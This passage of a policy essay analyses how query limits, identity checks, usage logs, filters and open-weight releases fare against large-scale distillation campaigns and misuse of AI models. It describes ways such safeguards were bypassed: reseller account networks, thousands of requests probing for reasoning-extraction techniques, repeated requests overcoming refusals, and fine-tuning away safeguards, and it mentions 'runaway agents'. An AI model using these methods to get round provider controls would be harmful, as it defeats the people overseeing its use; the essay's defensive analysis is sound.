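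Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. This made Claude the automated scorer in DeepSeek's training loop, so Anthropic could have limited scoring requests as well as sampling requests.

### What limit would have stopped them

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but someone who sends 22 messages a day reaches about 670 in a month.

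To cut the total to a tenth, a provider would have had to stop each account after about 67 exchanges, which would also have stopped many honest customers. The terminal agents that Bhandari and colleagues tested took 34 to 41 turns per task and made at least one model request per turn, so a programmer using such an agent would reach the limit during the second task.

Usage per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. A limit of 1,000 per account would have blocked more than two-thirds of its exchanges, unless it opened more accounts. That is the obvious response, and Anthropic found a single reseller network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Even at ten exchanges a day per account, a network of that size could collect 16 million in 80 days.

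Daily figures are available for some later campaigns. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers about a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The other rows come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
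|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

No daily limit separates these accounts from ordinary ones. A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would have affected Alibaba's busiest days, but not the average account in the other three rows. The number of accounts a campaign needs is its total exchanges divided by the product of the daily limit and the number of days. A campaign of 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days would need 640 accounts at a limit of 1,000 a day, 6,400 at 100 and 64,000 at ten.

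A limit still increases the size of the operation needed to get past it. If the limit is ten catalysts a day, a chemist who wants 1,000 needs either 100 days or 100 accounts, and an honest or careless chemist will probably not wait that long or find that many accounts. A hostile user with access to a network of 20,000 accounts could run 200 such searches a day under the same limit.

### How well established the campaigns are

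Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports US export controls on advanced chips, arguing that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls.

None of the three companies had responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed covered them. The Chinese government has responded to similar US accusations. After a White House memo in April accused entities mainly based in China of industrial-scale copying, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its leading model. China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's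 *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted the model's own technical innovations.

Other companies have reported copying too. OpenAI made similar allegations to Congress in February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts by researchers and private companies around the world to extract the abilities of Google's Gemini models. One campaign sent over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It does not say how many accounts took part or how many prompts Gemini answered before then.

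In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names the three companies from February along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six have extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

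The advisory lists models and purposes in detail but gives little of the underlying evidence, and some of its dates conflict. It says DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions, but they don't say so.

The accounts and requests seem well documented, since several companies found such campaigns on their own systems. How much the copied answers improved the rival models is far less certain. The evidence about accounts and requests is enough to judge the query limits, because the limits failed as soon as the requests went through.

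### Identity checks and regional bans

Users can get around a per-account rate limit by opening more accounts, so the limit's strength depends on how hard that is. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the categories it said fraudsters exploited most often. By September, it could require proof of identity when its systems detected signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Accounts that fail the check lose access.

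Suppose checks like these raise the cost of a fraudulent account to $20. The 24,000 accounts of the February campaigns would then cost $480,000, which might discourage some companies. But someone who needs only 1,000 answers could get them from two accounts of average use, for $40. Identity checks therefore add much more to the cost of mass copying than to the cost of a single harmful search.

The actual prices are lower than this example suggests. In a profile of the gray market that Uren draws on, the writer Zilan Qian describes intermediaries who supply accounts that have already passed phone, payment and identity checks, if necessary by recruiting real people to pass them. Access to Claude this way can cost 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because the resellers also sell records of their customers' exchanges to companies that train models.

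Regional bans also send people to resellers who aren't trying to copy anything. These people are most of the resellers' customers, and they include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China who have no legal way to buy the service. Their payments keep the resellers in business, and their requests hide the copying among ordinary traffic. Some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

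A regional ban is simpler to enforce in one respect, because the provider can establish a violation without settling what the user's research is for. The September report describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and then a program that generated and optimized new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers, but the same program could have produced incapacitating agents. Anthropic's biological filter let most of this work through by design, because it targets known weapons and could not determine the researcher's intentions. Anthropic closed the account for evading its regional restrictions.

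### Sharing signals and weakening answers

The US advisory recommends that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share what they observe, because campaigns spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns among the signals worth sharing. Sharing these signals could in principle support a query budget for each organization across all providers, which no provider can enforce alone.

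So far there is evidence that sharing information helps identify campaigns, but little evidence that it reduces them. Anthropic was already exchanging information with other companies in February. Its September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July alone, and about 190 million to five companies between March and July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the later figures don't support the hope that exposure would make the companies stop. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a longer-term argument from the White House official Michael Kratsios, that the abilities of copied models may not hold up as detection methods improve.

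Providers can also reduce what each answer reveals. Google and Anthropic show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to users suspected of copying, and the advisory also allows a provider to send these users to a weaker model without telling them. Adding noise to the answers can serve a similar purpose, just as noisy scores slow an adaptive search.

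These measures are risky for honest customers. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags about 121,000 accounts, and more than four in five of them are honest. If the chemist's account is wrongly flagged, her candidates get worse and she can't tell why. The advisory recommends that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but that doesn't help a chemist whom nobody recognizes as a researcher. Secretly altering answers would also defeat the purpose of a predictor built to be honest, such as LawZero's.

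### How a restricted release has held up

The remaining option is to sell a model only to approved customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic restricted the release to 40 major technology firms so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them.

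tportal's *Anthropic priznao* reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day its restricted release began. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that the group guessed where to find the model online, partly from details exposed in another company's data breach, and used it regularly. The group reportedly wanted to try the model rather than do harm. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond a contractor's systems.

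The restriction has worked better against copying. In September Anthropic reported seeing no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. The US agencies say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. A provider with 40 approved customers can ask each of them about unusual use. It can also set a budget for a whole organization, so that a customer can't exceed it by splitting requests among accounts. The April breach shows that the list has to cover everyone with a working login, including contractors, and that a small group can use a model for some time before anyone stops it.

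Requiring approval also excludes people who would use a model responsibly. An honest chemist may work for a small company that no provider would think to approve, and a list broad enough to include every such chemist would be much harder to supervise.

In June the US government imposed a much broader restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers. It understood that the government issued the order because of a method for getting around Fable's safeguards. Uren thinks controls this extreme would probably have prevented copying, but only because nobody could use the models.

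Access returned around July 1 with a new filter. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the filter blocks the method "in over 99% of cases". But a filter that fails even once in 100 attempts won't stop a user who can keep trying.

The September report describes a company that ran this kind of search against a different safeguard. The company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company collected the techniques that worked and used them in a larger campaign. This was an outer loop with a nearly exact scorer. In this case, a filter and a limit on attempts depend on each other, because the filter makes each attempt unlikely to succeed and the limit prevents an attacker from making enough attempts to succeed anyway.

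### What usage logs reveal

These campaigns can be described because providers keep usage logs. The logs record volume, and in February Anthropic also used them to link accounts that looked separate. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced requests to particular researchers at the company through their metadata. MiniMax's activity matched its public schedule of product releases. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

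Near-duplicate requests are another sign. A single instruction to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability, are hard to explain as ordinary use. The US advisory also recommends looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions that handle as much traffic as a large company. Use around the clock, without the pauses that people take, is also suspicious.

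A simple best-of-n search should be easy to find in usage logs because it sends the same question repeatedly. An adaptive search can leave even clearer traces if the user pastes results back into the next request. For example, Anthropic could describe how a Russian espionage group used AI agents to keep modifying its malware until security products no longer detected it. The group had asked the model to make the revisions, so Anthropic had records of part of the loop.

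But the campaigns that providers have reported were far larger than some optimization searches. The February total was 16,000 times the size of the chemist's thousand-candidate search, and LEVI came close to its best result on one task after about 50 evaluations. Fifty requests on one topic would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Repetition alone is also weak evidence of misuse, because many honest companies send the same instruction thousands of times to translate documents or sort customer complaints.

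### What the logs miss

The chemist scores her candidates on her own computer, so the provider's log lists 1,000 catalysts but doesn't show which one she kept or why. A student making a list for a class could produce the same log.

A user can also divide the loop between providers. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, sent security puzzles to one US company's leading model and then had Anthropic's Claude grade the answers. Each provider had a record of only its own part of the procedure, either producing the answers or grading them.

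According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the exchanges for training. The requests came from real people with unrelated problems, so they didn't resemble a search and had no repeated template to find. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer of such records can use a million answers without sending a query, so limits on the buyer's own account would not apply.

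### Why a log is not a cap

A cap blocks further queries, while a log usually records a query after the user has the answer, so using logs to limit queries depends on how quickly someone reacts. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a week's delay would have let about 20 million through. The chemist's search takes an afternoon, so even a daily review would find it only after she had identified her best candidate.

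Some systems react much faster, as Google's did to the campaign against Gemini's reasoning. A provider can automatically refuse queries once a live count reaches a limit, but this is a query budget, and it fails wherever the provider can't tell which accounts belong together.

Logs deter people who have something to lose if someone reads them. An employee may hesitate to run an unapproved search if their laboratory logs searches by name. Disposable accounts remove most of that deterrent. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries, including virologists working on a dangerous virus, covert access to Claude. Anthropic also helped take down the platform's network and informed other companies and governments, but the operator was back within days.

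Controls can still push a determined user to other models. Zhipu gave up on Fable 5 when its security safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which it judged less well protected. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones blocked such requests. Anthropic estimated that the researcher received mostly clerical help. Limiting the help in this way was a real benefit, but it came from filters on the stronger models rather than a cap on queries.

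### Retention and privacy

Usage logs are useful only as long as someone keeps them. Many business customers don't want their provider to keep any data, and some contracts promise zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store the content of requests and answers. Customers often have good reasons for wanting this. For example, a chemist's questions would show a competitor which reaction she is working on.

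The platform for virologists used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests, and its customers kept reaching Claude through such services after the May bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires retaining data as well as checking users and their institutions.

A full log makes misuse easier to find, but it also gives the provider, and anyone who breaks into its systems, a detailed view of customers' work. Anthropic reported that, while investigating the forwarded requests, it found names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords belonging to people who thought they were using another company's model. In one case it could describe surveillance footage a user had uploaded.

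A provider can count requests by storing the time, account and length of each one without its text, and it needs similar figures for billing anyway. These records are enough to enforce a query budget and to notice accounts that act together. To find near-duplicates, the provider must also store at least a compact fingerprint of each request, which a strict no-retention contract might forbid. A budget therefore intrudes less on privacy than searching the logs for dangerous patterns.

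### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems, and also requires them to monitor operation.

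High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products. A general model that answers chemistry questions isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so none of the three articles would normally apply to the chemist's search.

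As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so the timetable may have changed. The three articles require records and monitoring but do not limit how many queries a user may make.

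## Open-weight models: where no provider can count queries

A provider can limit or log only the requests that reach its computers. If the chemist downloads a model's weights (the numbers set during training), she can run the model on her own machine, and no company sees what she asks it or how often.

### What becomes of each control

Suppose her machine generates 1,000 tokens a second when it works on many answers at once. At 2,000 tokens per candidate catalyst, it could produce 1,000 candidates in about half an hour and 43,200 in a day.

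- A sample cap becomes a setting that she can change. A careful laboratory may still keep one, because extra samples find simulator errors wherever the model runs.
- Only her hardware limits the rate of queries, and a second machine doubles it.
- A ban on automated scorers becomes at most a license term. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which asks little more of users than to keep the copyright notice. A stricter license could forbid automated scoring, but the developer would have no way to notice a breach.
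- A usage log exists only if she keeps one.

A user who has the weights can also train the model on her best candidates. This changes the base distribution, so a sample cap no longer guarantees what it did before, even if she obeys it. Zhipu got all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 from further training of the same base model. Further training can therefore make a model more capable than it was at release.

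Some users of open models still access them through a provider. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese open models only through approved US-based companies, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. These hosts can count requests, but a customer who dislikes their limits can run the same model elsewhere.

A laboratory can also act as its own provider. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, which introduces an open model for US government science, points out that an institution holding the weights still has to design and enforce its own permissions and audit logs. An employer that runs both the model and the simulator on a central server could keep a full record of candidates, rounds and feedback, which an outside provider can't.

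The developer can't impose any of these controls after releasing a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can bypass built-in safeguards through further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got it to comply without further training by repeating the request a few times.

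### How far open models trail closed ones

A provider's limits still matter if its model can do things no open model can, so their value depends largely on how long that lead lasts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in that period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model and looked up the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag was six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

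Government testers report similar figures. AISI compared models on short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It judged the model similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, and in hacking to one from February 2026. The newest figures are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag of the best open models |
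|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

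The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would be another case of selection on a proxy score. Leading laboratories also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model proposes catalysts.

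An outer loop can shorten the lag, because the user of a weaker model can draw more samples. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Claude cost as much as about 45 with DeepSeek. A provider that caps its own model at ten samples may therefore be competing with a slightly weaker model that has no cap. But more computation doesn't always help. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to the 11th of 32 steps and then stalled.

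### How widely companies use them

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the US economy, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed models. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and inventory among the uses.

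In August, open models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 percent of the tokens that US customers requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites this figure from the House report and notes that it leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. The figure also covers only OpenRouter's customers.

Private use of open-weight models is hard to trace because anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, for example, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has since said that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

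### What a delay of months is worth

Anthropic released Mythos Preview with restricted access in April 2026. In September, according to the House report, a US developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The restriction had kept that ability scarce for about five months, which is one measure of the time a provider can gain. The House chairs estimated that removing the open model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

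AISI regards the five-month lag as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar. Once attackers have a comparable open-weight model, limits on the closed one no longer stop them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Because an exploit either works or fails, an attacker who repeatedly generates and tests candidates has a nearly exact way to score them.

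The delay helps the chemist much less, because her simulator will still have the same bug in five months unless someone fixes it. If a small model is good enough for her search, a provider's cap may gain no time. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier.

### The decision to release

The developer has full control of the weights until it publishes them, so a rule would naturally apply before release. Testers could measure what the model can do when a user draws a million samples, scores them and trains the model further, since any user can do all three after release. They should not count refusals or a provider's rate limit as protection.

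Governments have done little to require such tests. The US review of new frontier models is voluntary, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that it exempts open models from US companies. In November the Commerce Department removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

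On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed adding AI models to its list of restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the proposal was a draft, open for comment for a month, but that exporters had to register covered transfers immediately. It is less clear what counts as exporting a model, because a model is not a physical good. If China did restrict the publication of weights, the delay US providers can gain might become considerably longer, since Chinese companies make most of the leading open models.

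A US licensing system would raise a First Amendment question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The House committees propose a narrower measure, a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, which would not affect a private laboratory's searches.

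One developer's decision to withhold its weights also limits access only until another developer releases a comparable model. A release can't be undone, so a rule adopted later can't limit queries to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing is an obvious candidate, because someone who lacks the hardware for a large open model can rent it, and the company that rents out the chips can ask who the customer is.

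The United States now requires some checks of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency takes comments, which are open until January 19, 2027. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

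The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for a data center that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the resulting customer checks. Chip exporters must keep records of how the data center establishes who owns its customers and treat missing answers as a warning sign.

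The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That suits the rule's purpose of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models on US chips, but it is far too high to limit sampling. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second, a customer at the threshold could generate a million candidates in about 45 minutes. The chemist needs one chip for half an hour, and the rule doesn't apply to her if her company isn't from one of the listed countries.

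A lower threshold would catch more searches, but also many ordinary customers. Samples would still go uncounted, because identity checks establish only who rents a chip, not what it computes. The legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had earlier advised that export rules didn't cover computing services, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority.

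### Withholding data or the scorer

A developer can release a general model but withhold something that a dangerous search needs, for example by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. A user can remove the model's refusals, but would have to find the data elsewhere to add the missing knowledge.

Repeated sampling weakens this protection if the user can recognize success. Suppose the omission reduces the share of dangerous molecules among the model's proposals from one in a thousand to one in a million. At $1 per million tokens, the expected cost of generating one rises from $2 to $2,000. That might discourage a curious student, but not an organized group with a good scorer.

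Keeping the scorer private looks more promising. An accurate toxicity predictor, or a simulator built on unpublished measurements, could stay on its owner's servers while anyone can download the generator. The owner could then limit scoring queries, as organizers of machine-learning competitions limit submissions. A user might try to train a copy on the scorer's answers, but Gao and colleagues found that a proxy trained on too few comparisons does little better than chance. A tight enough query budget would therefore hinder both optimizing against the scorer and copying it.

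This works only if no adequate scorer is already public. It also doesn't help when anyone can test the target at home, as with software.

### The case for releasing weights

Query limits also obstruct outside scrutiny. Confirming that a cap of 1,000 samples is safe can mean checking 300,000 outputs, which an auditor can do with the weights but not within a customer's query budget. Much of the evidence on repeated sampling, including Brown and colleagues' results, comes from open models. AISI warns about the risks of releasing weights but also says that some of its own safety research requires them.

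Holding the weights also protects users from the provider. A laboratory can keep one version of a model for years and repeat an experiment exactly. The provider cannot secretly weaken the model's answers or read the laboratory's unpublished questions. It also cannot switch the model off, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June.

There is also a political argument for open models. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model, and Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would just send them to Chinese ones. If only a few companies have the best models, those companies decide who may run a large search and for what purpose.

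Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's runaway agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article counters that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

These arguments are strong for most models, including any that would at worst lead a chemist to a poor catalyst. They are weaker for a model that would make a mass-casualty weapon much easier to build, because one hostile user could do more harm than many honest users do good, and nobody could withdraw the model after its release. Tech Policy Press takes a sensible middle position, opposing both a ban on open models and their exemption from duties to reduce risk.

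### LawZero's own models

LawZero does not appear to have said publicly whether it will release the weights of a Scientist AI. In the closest statement, Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will need to be restricted and regulated, which is hard to reconcile with unrestricted downloads.

Bengio does not oppose open models in general. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* reports that his early work at LawZero would build on open-source models. FAR.AI's profile page, *Yoshua Bengio*, lists him as a co-author of a 2025 paper on managing the risks of open weights. The paper identifies 16 technical problems and calls for openness about research methods and evaluations as well as weights.

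Publishing the weights would undo much of the Scientist AI's protection against misuse, because the question filter and the guardrail both run in software around the predictor. Someone with the weights could run the predictor without that software, ask about the behavior of agents, and rank plans by the predictor's estimates of harm.
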